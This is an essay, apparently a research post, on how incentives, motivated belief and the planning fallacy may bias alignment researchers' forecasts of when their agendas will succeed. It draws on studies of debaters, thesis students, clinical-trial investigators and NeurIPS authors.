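Some people forecast mainly to gain a reputation as good forecasters. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models this for economic forecasters, and its results don't depend on anyone preferring early or late dates.

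Suppose the consensus is that an agenda will take 20 years, and a forecaster has private evidence that points to 8. If she gives the two equal weight, her honest forecast is 14 years. This is the shrinkage formula with w = 0.5, applied to years instead of their logarithms.

Suppose that her audience will eventually learn how long the agenda took, and will judge her by how accurate her private evidence was. The audience assumes she is honest, so if she says 14, it will infer that her evidence pointed to 8. But her own best guess is 14, so she would like the audience to think her evidence pointed to 14. She therefore says 17, which is what an honest person with that evidence would say. In general, she gives her private evidence a weight of w² instead of w.

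A contest has the opposite effect. Suppose a large number of forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest. If the answer turns out to be near the consensus, many people will have guessed it and will have to share the prize. A forecaster who moves a little further from the consensus than her honest estimate loses almost nothing in accuracy and has fewer rivals if she is right. When all of them reason this way, each gives her private evidence a weight of

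C = (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2

where r is how precise her evidence is relative to the consensus (the ratio of the inverse variances). With r = 1, C is about 0.62, compared with an honest weight of 0.5.

| Private evidence points to | Honest forecast | To look well informed | To win a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 14 years | 17 years | 12.6 years |
| 32 years | 26 years | 23 years | 27.4 years |

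Neither incentive consistently makes forecasts earlier or later. The direction depends on which side of the consensus a person's evidence falls.

The shading in the third column works only on a naive audience. If the audience knows that forecasters shade their forecasts, it will discount what they say, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecasters then can't convey everything they know. In their simplest example, a forecaster says only whether her evidence is above or below the consensus, so her forecast is unbiased but vague. In an alignment survey, this might look like many respondents saying "somewhat sooner than most people think" and declining to be more specific.

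The results also change if forecasters know how good they are. A talented forecaster gets better evidence, so her forecasts differ more from the consensus on average, which gives others a reason to exaggerate to look like her. If the audience instead commits to judging people simply by the size of their errors, forecasters do best by reporting honestly.

Ottaviani and Sørensen review evidence suggesting that forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus more often than they shade their forecasts toward it. Stock analysts who depart from the consensus on company earnings tend to depart too far, although some economists have questioned the strength of the statistical evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen also cite a 1997 analysis by Stark suggesting that forecasters face similar incentives in anonymous and public surveys. Someone who has already published a date may repeat it in an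 anonymous survey, so anonymity may reduce motivated reporting less than one would hope.

These models fit insiders badly because they assume that a forecaster can't influence the outcome and doesn't care what people do with her forecast. An insider works on the outcome and may want the reader's money. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and a direct interest in the audience's response in one framework, which is closer to an insider's position. The simpler models may fit outsiders and skeptics better, since they often have little to gain from an early or late date itself but have reputations to protect. A funder who consults them to avoid insiders' incentives should therefore still expect some distortion.

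All the models also assume that the outcome becomes known. When an agenda might take twenty years, an audience will mostly judge forecasters on whether they sound well informed now.

### Does gloom bring respect?

Researchers may have an incentive to sound pessimistic about their own agendas. An insider who gives her agenda a 5% chance of success seems to be speaking against her interests, so people may trust her more than a colleague who says 60%. She also risks little, because she will look right if the agenda fails, and few people will complain about her forecast if it succeeds. In a field with few finished agendas, colleagues can't easily judge a newcomer by results. They may instead judge her by whether she appreciates the difficulties, and she can show that quickly by calling everything hopeless.

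Even a researcher who doesn't enjoy gloom will report a later date than she believes if the respected people in her community are pessimistic and she shades her estimate toward theirs. In the table above, a forecaster whose honest estimate was 14 years said 17 because everyone else said 20. Since alignment researchers can be wrong about what their colleagues believe, they might even shade their estimates toward a consensus that doesn't exist.

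Some testimony is consistent with social pressure on AI safety researchers to sound pessimistic. One person came back from an AI safety retreat joking that there were two kinds of researcher, those who thought most AI safety research was useless and those who thought all of it was. The organizer of a survey of 44 people working on AI risk, who was known to think the risk was high, acknowledged that this could have influenced the answers. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that misaligned AI would drastically reduce the value of the future, while a similar survey had a median of only 10% for a broader question. But the organizer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment group whose staff gave by far the gloomiest answers and made up a larger share of this survey's sample than of the other's. Because the samples and the wording both differed, the gap is weak evidence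 that anyone was trying to please the organizer.

Other testimony describes the opposite pressure, toward lower estimates. The survey participant who was tempted to sound less worried also twice realized they had unintentionally given uncharacteristically low probabilities of transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did). Both times, they had been talking to people who seemed likely to balk at a high probability. The organizer of the 44-person survey said people might do this in public because calling a risk unlikely but worrying makes them sound like sober scientists, while calling it likely makes them sound like crackpots.

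If both kinds of pressure are real, a researcher could sound gloomier than she is to colleagues and more hopeful than she is to a general audience. But these are a few people's recollections, and most of them concern AI risk or the arrival of AI, not the success of an agenda. They show that some people feel these pressures, but not how common the pressures are or how many years they add to an estimate.

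Researchers may be pessimistic because the evidence supports pessimism. In one online argument, a critic suspected a selection effect because the alignment community had produced far more arguments that alignment is hard than that it is easy. Someone replied that it is also easier to find arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat. If most of the good arguments favor one side, a community that selects for good arguments will end up with a one-sided collection. The critic objected that the shape of the Earth has overwhelming empirical support, while much of the case about alignment was still theoretical. That difference justifies more uncertainty about alignment, but it doesn't show that anyone is signaling.

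Researchers can also be sincerely pessimistic and wrong. People who struggle with a problem every day feel its difficulty more than outsiders do, and may feel much the same whether the solution is one year away or thirty. The writer who appealed for more researchers cited Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was fifty years away and helped achieve it two years later.

Researchers' estimates may be pessimistic on average because they are signaling, because they are responding to the evidence, or because their daily work discourages them. Asking the same people the same question twice, once in front of their colleagues and once privately with nothing at stake, would help separate signaling from the other two explanations. If they are signaling, their private answers should be more hopeful. Otherwise, the two answers should be about the same. It would also help to know whether they are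 pessimistic about their own agenda or only about everyone else's, because criticizing the alternatives can make one's own approach look better.

### Telling the incentives apart

The same kind of comparison would help with the other incentives. Most of them should make a person's answer change with the audience, but a contest among sincere applicants should not, and its effect would show up only in the results.

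| Incentive | Predicted direction | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a funding contest by exaggerating | Earlier, or more probable | People give earlier dates in proposals than they give privately |
| A funder choosing among sincere dates | Earlier among the winners | Winners' private dates match their proposals, but they run later when more teams applied |
| Fear of being held to a date | Later | Dates move back when someone promises to check them, and teams often finish early |
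| Recruiting | Toward the middle | Very early and very late dates are rarer in recruiting talks than in private |
| A funder who pays for urgency | Later for the whole problem, earlier for the milestone | The gap between the two dates is wider in proposals to that funder |
| Looking well informed to a naive audience | Toward the consensus | Results tend to fall further from the consensus than the forecasts did |
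| Winning a forecasting contest | Away from the consensus | Results tend to fall closer to the consensus than the forecasts did |
| Pessimism signaling | Later, or less probable | People are gloomier in front of pessimistic colleagues than in private |

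## Experiments that give people a stake or a choice

Insiders chose their stake in an agenda, so comparing them with outsiders can't show how the stake itself affects their estimates. Experimenters can instead assign stakes at random. If the groups' beliefs then differ by more than chance would explain, the stake caused the difference, either directly or through something it led people to do, such as thinking up arguments for one side.

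### Arguing for a randomly assigned side

Debating tournaments routinely assign people a stake at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. In each round, the organizers announced a motion, such as one regretting the EU's freedom of movement, and a random draw decided which teams argued for it. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and weren't allowed to research the topic.

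Just before they spoke, the debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement was true. The statement, if true, would help one side's case. They also estimated the probability that the side in favour would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Their own debate was excluded, so the question measured their confidence in the case rather than in themselves. They could win money for accurate answers to both questions. Finally, they divided a small sum between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

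The two sides' factual beliefs were the same at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion gave probabilities 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did for facts that favoured it, and 5.9 points higher for their side winning in the other rooms. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A comparison with the neutral judges suggests that both sides moved about equally, so a typical debater moved by half of each gap, or 3 to 4 points. The two sides' charity choices differed too little to rule out chance.

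Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about a fifth of what earlier laboratory studies had found. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier effects may have been larger because journals favour large effects and laboratory researchers pick unusually polarizing topics. Topic also mattered at the tournaments, where the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism.

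The debate didn't close the gaps. After an hour of argument, the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points. The gap in confidence, which the researchers measured again only online, was 7.9. The debaters had listened, since they could list more of their opponents' arguments than before. The difference in factual beliefs between politically left- and right-leaning debaters also shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4. They seem to have learned from the debate except where they had a side to defend. At the online tournaments, about 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained at the end of the preliminary rounds, on the second day.

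The gap in factual beliefs was 10 points among debaters with less than the median years of debating experience and about 4 points among the others. But Schwardmann and colleagues found no such difference in debaters' confidence that their side had the better case. That confidence is probably closer than the factual beliefs to a researcher's confidence in her own agenda, so these results give little reason to expect senior researchers to be immune to the bias.

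The debaters may have become biased without any wishful thinking. They came up with more arguments for their own side, as their task required, and then seem to have judged the motion as if they had searched both sides equally hard. A researcher who spends years looking for ways to make an agenda work could make the same mistake without wanting anything to be true. Belief was also rewarded, since debaters whose views happened to match their assigned side scored higher. Similarly, an insider who believes her agenda will succeed as early as she says may be a better fundraiser than one who is pretending.

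### Paying people to be accurate

If people only pretend to be optimistic, they should stop when pretending costs them money. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize for accuracy between 5 and 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and about 8 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but a fall of that size could easily be due to chance.

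Bias cost the debaters little, even when the prize was large. The neutral judges, who answered the same factual questions, had a 69% chance of winning the 50 euros under the scoring rule, compared with about 65% for the debaters. A debater's bias therefore cost her about 2 euros on average.

Simmons and Massey's *Is Optimism Real?* (2012) tested more directly whether people believe their optimistic predictions. Simmons and Massey offered American football fans either 5 or 50 dollars for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Some fans had a favourite team in the game, while others did not. Those with a favourite were much more likely than neutral fans to pick that team, even for 50 dollars. This is hard to explain as a mere show of loyalty, since a wrong pick would lose them the whole prize.

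Both results suggest that much of people's optimism comes from motivated belief or honest mistakes rather than motivated reporting. A funder who offered the ten insiders a bonus for accuracy might still get the same estimate of eight years. But neither experiment put anything like a career at stake, and people who would be frank for 50 dollars might not be if they could lose a grant as a result.

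### Finishing a thesis

The experiments so far concern beliefs about facts and contests. The classic source on time estimates is Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis at the University of Waterloo and asked when they would submit it. The students gave a best estimate, a date "if everything went as well as it possibly could", and a date if everything went as poorly as it could.

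| Prediction | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The theses took 64% longer than the students' best estimates, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date. The 64% figure excludes four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger.

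Even so, students who expected to take longer usually did. Their best estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times. A thesis coordinator who knew the typical overrun could have added it to the predictions to improve them, just as subtracting 40 points made the insiders' forecasts the most accurate in the earlier example. Asking students for the worst case was less useful. It removed most of the average bias, but the typical error stayed at about 23 days because some students now predicted dates that were much too late.

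In another of the studies by Buehler and colleagues, about 100 students each named a school project and a household task that they meant to finish within a week. The school projects they eventually finished took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and the household tasks took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. On average, students were 74% sure they would finish the school project by the date they predicted, but 37% did so.

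Another group of students thought aloud while predicting. Of their spoken thoughts, 71% were about how the work would go, only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past projects, mostly successes. When the students had to explain an earlier missed date, they tended to blame something external and temporary.

These students had no funder, and most weren't trying to recruit anyone. Their optimism came largely from planning the work in detail and treating the plan as a forecast. In a later study, telling students to write out how their past experience applied to the new task eliminated the average bias but didn't make individual predictions more accurate. Enough students became too pessimistic to offset those who were still too optimistic.

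### Predicting for someone else

If people are optimistic because they are absorbed in their own plans, an observer should predict more accurately. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students to predict when another student would finish a computer assignment, with three observers for each of 41 students. All observers knew the deadline and the student's own prediction. The researchers randomly decided whether they also saw the student's plans, the student's recollections of how long past work had taken, or both.

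The students doing the assignment predicted on average that they would take 5.5 days, which was 1.3 days too early, since they took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too late. The observers' typical error was somewhat larger, at 2.7 days against 1.8, although that difference could be due to chance. The observers were about as good as the students at telling who would finish early and who would finish late.

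About half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2% of the students. The record misled them in this case, because the students finished sooner than they remembered finishing similar work. But observers who saw only the plans still predicted 8.0 days. The record therefore explains little of the difference, and reading an insider's plan evidently doesn't make an outsider as confident in it as the insider is. Observers also thought more than the students did about what could go wrong.

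The midpoint of the students' and the observers' average predictions is 7.0 days, which is very close to the actual time, but this is partly luck. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to be too optimistic when a task takes longer than the person's earlier tasks did, and both groups would then err in the same direction.

The observers and the students came from separate studies, so they weren't randomly assigned to their roles. This makes the comparison weaker than the one between debaters, although there is no obvious reason why the observers would have been more pessimistic by nature.

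### Rewards for speed, and an audience

A reward for finishing early seems to make people predict that they will finish earlier. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald reported in 1997 that people who expected a tax refund predicted earlier finish dates for their tax returns than people who didn't expect a refund, but did not file any sooner. Refunds were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

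MacDonald (1995) assigned rewards experimentally in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, a thesis that Buehler supervised. People solved two timed rounds of anagrams and then predicted how long a third would take. Some could win money for finishing quickly, some for predicting accurately, some for both and some for neither.

Two experiments that offered prizes had mixed results. In the first, a prize for accuracy made people more over-optimistic, mostly because they took longer over the anagrams. That didn't happen again in the second experiment. There, people with a prize for speed predicted shorter times, but they also worked faster, so their predictions partly came true.

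The reasons people gave are easier to interpret. People offered a prize for accuracy were more likely to average their earlier times, while those offered a prize for speed tended to dismiss them and expect to improve. A researcher whose funder rewards early results may likewise find reasons to dismiss past delays.

MacDonald also describes a 1993 experiment in which Byram asked people to estimate how long a task would take before they knew whether they would have to do it. When Byram later had them come to the laboratory and estimate again, their second estimates were even further below the time they needed. The same people made both estimates, so a difference in temperament can't explain the change. This suggests that some of an insider's optimism could appear only after she has committed to the work.

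The evidence on audiences appears to conflict. In the study of school projects and household tasks, Buehler and colleagues told half of the students that the study's purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions. If the students had been trying to look good, that warning should have made them more careful, but both groups were equally optimistic.

*The social implications of planning* (Pezzo, 2006) varied the audience for predictions made by 85 participants. Some told a familiar experimenter how long a task would take, and others predicted anonymously. Only the predictions made aloud were too optimistic on average. They were also less closely related to the actual times, so the audience reduced discrimination as well as calibration. Half of the participants had just been led to believe they had finished an earlier task late, which made no clear difference to the bias.

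Both findings could be right, because anonymity removes the wish to look capable and a warning that someone will check the answer doesn't. But Pezzo disagrees with Buehler's group about how much optimism remains when nobody is watching, and a sample of 85 is too small to settle that. Anonymity is easy to offer in a survey of insiders and might reduce their optimism a good deal.

### Volunteers for a contest

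In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Camerer and Lovallo let people choose whether to enter a market that had room for only a few profitable firms. An entrant's earnings depended on her rank among the entrants, which was random in some rounds and based on skill at puzzles or trivia in others.

More people entered when skill decided the ranking, as expected if they overrated themselves. This increase was much larger in sessions where people had volunteered knowing that their earnings would depend on skill. The volunteers seem to have reasoned that they were good at trivia and forgotten that the others had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect.

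Alignment researchers could make the same mistake when they compare agendas. A team may have excellent reasons to think its approach is promising but overlook that every rival team had excellent reasons for choosing its own. That would distort the team's estimate of whether it will be the one to succeed or win a grant, but not necessarily its estimate of how long the work will take.

People can also neglect selection when they learn from other people's results. In Jehiel's model, newcomers become too optimistic because they see only the projects that someone chose to pursue. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2022) tested this in *Everyday econometricians* with an investment game where players could learn from the outcomes of other people's investments. The players tended to ignore the cases they couldn't see and invest too readily. So people make this mistake even in a simple game, where they have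 a much better chance of noticing it than a student reading about past alignment agendas does.

### Is optimism a stable trait?

Selection could also work on temperament. If ambitious agendas attract people who are optimistic about everything, insiders will give early dates whichever agenda they work on. This requires a person's optimism to carry over from one forecast to the next.

Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke, in *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, tested whether some developers are consistently more optimistic than others. They hired 20 experienced developers to estimate and then complete the same five programming tasks, and compared every pair of developers. In 68% of pairs, the developer who was more optimistic on the first three tasks was also more optimistic on the last two, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

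General measures of optimism did worse. Questionnaires about how people explain events, or whether they expect good things in life, picked the more optimistic forecaster in 45% to 60% of pairs across four studies. Asking the developers how optimistic they were about their estimates gave 56%. Jørgensen and Faugli's *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*, which appears to use data from two of the same studies, mentions a student whose questionnaire score was the most pessimistic of 25 but who made the most over-optimistic forecast of an exam grade.

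These percentages give a rough estimate of how much selection on temperament could matter. If both quantities follow bell curves, 68% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54, and 56% to about 0.19. In the earlier example of a 20-year agenda, the 16% of people with the earliest estimates gave 7 years on average. If the agenda instead attracted the 16% who call themselves most optimistic (correlation 0.19), their mean estimate would be about 16 years. If it attracted the 16% with the most optimistic record on similar forecasts (correlation 0.54), the mean would be about 11 years.

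People drawn to an agenda by an optimistic temperament should bias the estimate much less than people drawn to it because they think it will succeed soon. The numbers are rough, since 20 developers are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A surveyor who wanted to correct for temperament should probably look at each person's past forecasts instead of using a personality test.

### The reward for being negative

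Signaling pessimism makes sense only if it earns pessimists respect. Amabile tested something close to this in *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983) by having people read excerpts from favourable and unfavourable book reviews. They thought the negative reviewers were more intelligent, competent and expert than the positive ones, but less likeable.

The experiment supports the idea that harsh judgments can impress an audience. It doesn't show that people become harsher in order to impress, or that harshness impresses in a field where most of the audience knows the subject. The reviewers were also criticizing someone else's work. An alignment researcher who wants to look clever can get the same effect by being gloomy about other people's agendas while staying hopeful about her own. If anything, then, the experiment gives more reason to expect pessimism about an agenda from outsiders than from the people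 working on it.

### From days to decades

Applying the thesis students' overrun to the eight-year estimate gives about 13 years, but there is little reason to trust that number. The students were nearly done when they made their predictions, and they knew that a thesis can be finished because other students finish one every year, whereas an alignment agenda may never succeed. The students' habit of forecasting from a plan probably carries over to alignment researchers.

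Deadlines also limited how late the students finished. In the study of school projects, the correlation between the deadline and the finishing date was 0.82, and most students with a deadline met it even though they missed their own prediction. A research agenda has no such deadline for success. Grants have deadlines, but a team can meet one by writing a report, even if the agenda hasn't succeeded.

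People are probably also more optimistic when a result is further away. At the start of a semester, 16 of the 25 software engineering students in Jørgensen's exam study expected an A or a B. Ten expected one just before the exam and five just after it, and nine received an A or a B. The students knew more about their own performance by the later estimates, but Jørgensen and colleagues point out that other studies have found the same shift toward realism as a result approaches. A researcher whose result is ten years away may stay optimistic for most of the time she works on the agenda.

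An alignment researcher also gets little practice at estimating. The developers had five tasks within about 30 to 60 hours of work, and they seemed to become more cautious after a task overran. She may not finish a single agenda before she has to estimate the next one. Writing out how past experience bears on the new project removed the students' average bias, but this method requires relevant past experience.

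How the effect of a stake grows with time is the hardest question to answer. Fifteen minutes of preparation separated opposing debaters by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If a stake shifted time estimates by the same proportion, and people's estimates had the spread used in the earlier examples, randomly assigned advocates of a 20-year agenda would estimate about 18 years and opponents about 22. That gap of about four years is much smaller than the one in the worked example, where choice alone produced estimates of 7 and 24.5 years. But a researcher argues for her agenda for years, to people who control her salary, and no experiment with students or debaters can show whether the effect would accumulate over that time or level off after the first week.

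A training programme with more qualified applicants than places to work on a research agenda could fill the places by lottery. It could ask the winners and losers when they expect the agenda to succeed, at the start and again each year. If the winners' dates moved earlier relative to the losers', working on the agenda would be the likely cause. But the shift might not be bias, because the winners would also have learned more about the agenda, and no one could tell until it was clear whose dates were right.

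## Researchers' forecasts of their own projects, checked against results

Clinical trials are a good place to compare what researchers say about their own projects with what happens. Each trial starts with a stated goal and a planned end date, and trials finish often, whereas few alignment agendas have finished.

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, made this comparison for principal investigators, the researchers in charge of a trial. Every month from September 2013 to April 2017, they searched the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov for new trials that hadn't started recruiting patients. They emailed one investigator per trial, 4,443 in all, and 740 (16.7%) answered. Each investigator gave the probability of three events:

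- The trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome, its main measure of whether the treatment works.
- It would recruit the planned number of patients by the time it closed.
- It would close by the completion date in its first registry entry.

By June 2019, enough trials had progressed for Benjamin and colleagues to score the forecasts. They used base rates from other trials as a benchmark: 48.3% for a positive result, 54.0% for full recruitment and 27.3% for finishing on time.

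| Event | Trials scored | Average forecast | Happened | Investigators' Brier score | Base-rate Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events, especially timing. Their forecasts of recruitment and timing scored worse than answering 50% every time, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. Using the base rate as the forecast would have scored much better on both.

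### When a discount helps

The last column, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The investigators had some ability to tell which trials would get a positive result and almost none to tell which would finish on time. Trials they thought more likely than not to get a positive result did so 56% of the time, against 43% for all trials. Trials they thought more likely than not to finish on time did so 14% of the time, against 13% for all trials.

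This determines how useful a uniform discount is. Subtracting the average error from every forecast lowers the Brier score by the square of that error. The next table compares the discounted forecasts with those of someone who ignores the investigators and gives every trial the group's actual success rate.

| Event | Points subtracted | Discounted Brier score | Same forecast for every trial |
|---|---|---|---|
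| Positive primary result | 16 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 36 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Finished on time | 59 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

After the discount, the investigators' forecasts of their results are useful, but using their forecasts of an on-time finish is still worse than ignoring them. The discount pushes some of the on-time forecasts below zero, and raising those to zero would narrow the gap but probably not close it. A funder would have to guess the discount before seeing the results. With only 104 trials, the AUC for forecasts of positive results could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85.

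The planned dates still contain some information. The thesis students in the previous section also missed their dates, yet students who expected to take longer usually did. An investigator who plans a four-year trial will probably take longer than one who plans a one-year trial, even if both are equally likely to be late. The question about finishing on time can't measure this knowledge of which projects will take longer. A funder might therefore do well to multiply every insider's planned duration by a typical overrun factor, and give little weight to how confident each insider is of finishing on time.

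### Were the trials really that late?

Benjamin and colleagues' on-time rate of 13.4% is low enough to raise doubts about how they counted. They sampled the 536 trials whose planned completion date had already passed, and counted a trial as late if the registry still listed it as open after that date. Including unfinished trials was sensible, because leaving them out would have removed many of the worst delays. But the sample excludes roughly 200 trials with later planned dates, so it favours trials with short schedules, and some of those schedules may have been unrealistically short.

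The base rate of 27.3% is probably too high because it covers only trials with an actual completion date in the registry, which leaves out overdue trials that were still running. The investigators who answered the survey may therefore not have been unusually late.

Registry records also go out of date. *Publication of Results of Registered Trials With Published Study Protocols, 2011-2022* found that 13% of trials with published results still had an unknown status on ClinicalTrials.gov. *Planned, ongoing and completed tuberculosis treatment trials* notes that researchers don't always update end dates, so a finished trial can look unfinished. Some trials that Benjamin and colleagues counted as late may have finished on time. But for the average forecast of 72% to be right, about two thirds of the trials counted as late would have to have finished on time.

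Shadbolt, Naufal and colleagues (2023) provide an independent check in *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment*. They took 2,542 surgical trials registered between 2010 and 2014, excluded those with unknown status, and checked the registry in October 2021, late enough to give nearly all of them time to finish. Only 20.4% had finished within their planned duration. Allowing an overrun of up to 10% raised this to 23.8%, so the low rate isn't due to a strict definition of "on time". Recruitment targets were met in 45.9% of trials, close to the 42.7% in the survey.

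So 13.4% may overstate lateness somewhat, but not nearly enough to make the forecasts accurate. Among the surgical trials that finished late, the median overrun was 67%, or about a year. The thesis students overran by 64%, on a task of weeks rather than years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the surgical one leaves out trials that finished on time and trials that never finished. Still, they give some reason to think that proportional overruns aren't much smaller for longer projects.

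### Why the investigators were wrong

The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Selection must have played some part, since few people start a trial of a treatment they expect to fail. Confident investigators may also have been more willing to answer the email, although respondents and their trials looked broadly similar to a random sample of 100 non-respondents and theirs.

The investigators may also have believed their forecasts and fallen for the planning fallacy, which would fit the large error about time. Or they may have said what they thought an investigator ought to say. Benjamin and colleagues mention a wish to project confidence, and they did not pay the investigators for accuracy.

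When academics with no control over their funding asked investigators how likely they were to meet their registered dates, the average answer was 72%. This counts against the idea that investigators knowingly register early dates to please funders, since an investigator who thought she had a 25% chance of meeting her date should have told the academics 25%. Either most investigators believed in their dates or they kept up the pretence when they had little to gain from it.

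Carelessness is another possible explanation. More than nine in ten forecasts were multiples of five, and many investigators gave a positive result a probability of exactly 50%. Benjamin and Kimmelman's *The Research Optimist's Defense* discusses the objection that researchers aren't used to thinking in probabilities, which makes their stated optimism hard to interpret. Some investigators may also never have worked out how many patients they could expect to recruit. White and Hind's *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research* describes recruitment estimates as often poorly done, if done at all.

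Trials are also hard to predict, and oncologists forecasting other people's trials have shown little skill too. Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) review five studies of such forecasts in *Predicting clinical trial results*. They conclude that individual experts' forecasts are often uninformative, but that expert forecasts contain a signal about which trials will be positive, especially when combined. Averaging cancels individual noise but not shared optimism, so a funder who averages ten insiders' forecasts still needs to discount the result.

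### The effects that investigators assume

Before a cancer trial begins, its investigators assume how large the treatment's effect will be and use that assumption to calculate how many patients they need. Protocols record the assumption, so comparing it with the observed effect seems like an easy way to measure optimism without a survey.

Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2011), in *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, compared the effects investigators expected with those observed in 359 large trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. Only 17% of the trials had effects that matched the investigators' expectations. The median ratio of observed to assumed effects was 1.34 in conclusive trials and 1.86 in inconclusive ones, where 1 means the assumption was right. In many cancer trials, the effect is a hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death or relapse on the new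 and old treatments. If investigators assumed a hazard ratio of 0.70 (a rate 30% lower), a ratio of 1.34 means they observed about 0.94, which is hardly any benefit.

*'Optimism bias' in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials* (Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison for 130 trials published between 2007 and 2017. The median ratio was 1.07 in trials that found a significant benefit and 1.32 in the rest. Only 9.8% of trials found an effect as large as the one assumed, although the ratios look like an improvement. The difference between the two groups is also weak evidence of how their investigators think, because a trial is more likely to reach significance if its observed effect is large. Successful trials will therefore tend to look better calibrated regardless of what their investigators believed.

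Benjamin and colleagues raise the more serious objection that investigators may assume a large effect because they can't recruit enough patients to detect a small one. By a standard formula, a trial with the usual error rates (5% for false positives and 20% for missed effects) needs about 250 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 0.70 and about 630 to detect 0.80. An investigator who believes the ratio is 0.80 but can only enrol enough patients for 250 deaths might write 0.70 in the protocol rather than give up the trial, and the protocol would then overstate the benefit she actually expects.

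Zakeri and colleagues found that 64.6% of the trials gave no rationale for the assumed effect. This is consistent with investigators working backwards from the number of patients they could get, but also with overconfidence. Measuring alignment researchers' optimism from their grant proposals would have the same problem, because applicants for a three-year grant will propose a three-year plan whatever they believe. Asking researchers for a probability, as Benjamin and colleagues did, is a better test.

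### Machine learning researchers and their own papers

Many alignment researchers submit papers to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked everyone who submitted a paper to NeurIPS 2021 how likely the conference was to accept it. They received 9,907 forecasts, about 27% of the possible number. The question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, which was about 21%.

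The median forecast of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, and the mean was 67.7%. The conference accepted 25.8% of papers that year. Forecasts of up to 35% were well calibrated. Above that level, forecasts were unrelated to the results, so an author who said 90% was about as likely to have a paper accepted as one who said 40%.

The planning fallacy can't explain this, because the authors had already finished and submitted their papers. Some may have exaggerated in case reviewers saw their answers, even though the organizers promised that reviewers wouldn't. More likely, they neglected selection. Like the volunteers in Camerer and Lovallo's trivia contests, they forgot that the other 9,000 papers also came from people who thought their work was good. Telling them the base rate didn't make their forecasts much more accurate.

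Experience helped a little. Authors whom the conference had invited to review papers had a Brier score of 0.36, and those invited to oversee reviewers had 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than authors with neither invitation, but anyone who repeated the 21% in the question would have done better still, with a score of about 0.19.

Some of the authors' errors were unavoidable. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two independent committees, they reached different decisions on 23% of them. Authors who ranked their own papers by scientific contribution disagreed with the conference's decisions 34% of the time, and co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed with each other 32% of the time. This noise limits how well anyone can predict which papers will be accepted. But it doesn't justify an average forecast of 68%, because someone who knows that decisions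 are partly random should stay closer to the base rate.

Getting a paper accepted is only loosely comparable to an agenda succeeding. Papers compete for limited places, so most must be rejected, whereas several alignment agendas could succeed at once. The survey is better evidence about researchers who expect their own agenda to win a grant or become the field's main approach.

### Experts who were too slow

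An agenda usually involves several teams, so forecasts for whole technologies may be a better comparison than forecasts for single trials or papers. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts came from expert surveys and from simple models in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, or every time cumulative production doubles. Almost all the forecasts were too pessimistic about progress, so the energy experts made the opposite mistake to the trial investigators. The models did better than the experts, whose ranges contained the true cost much less often.

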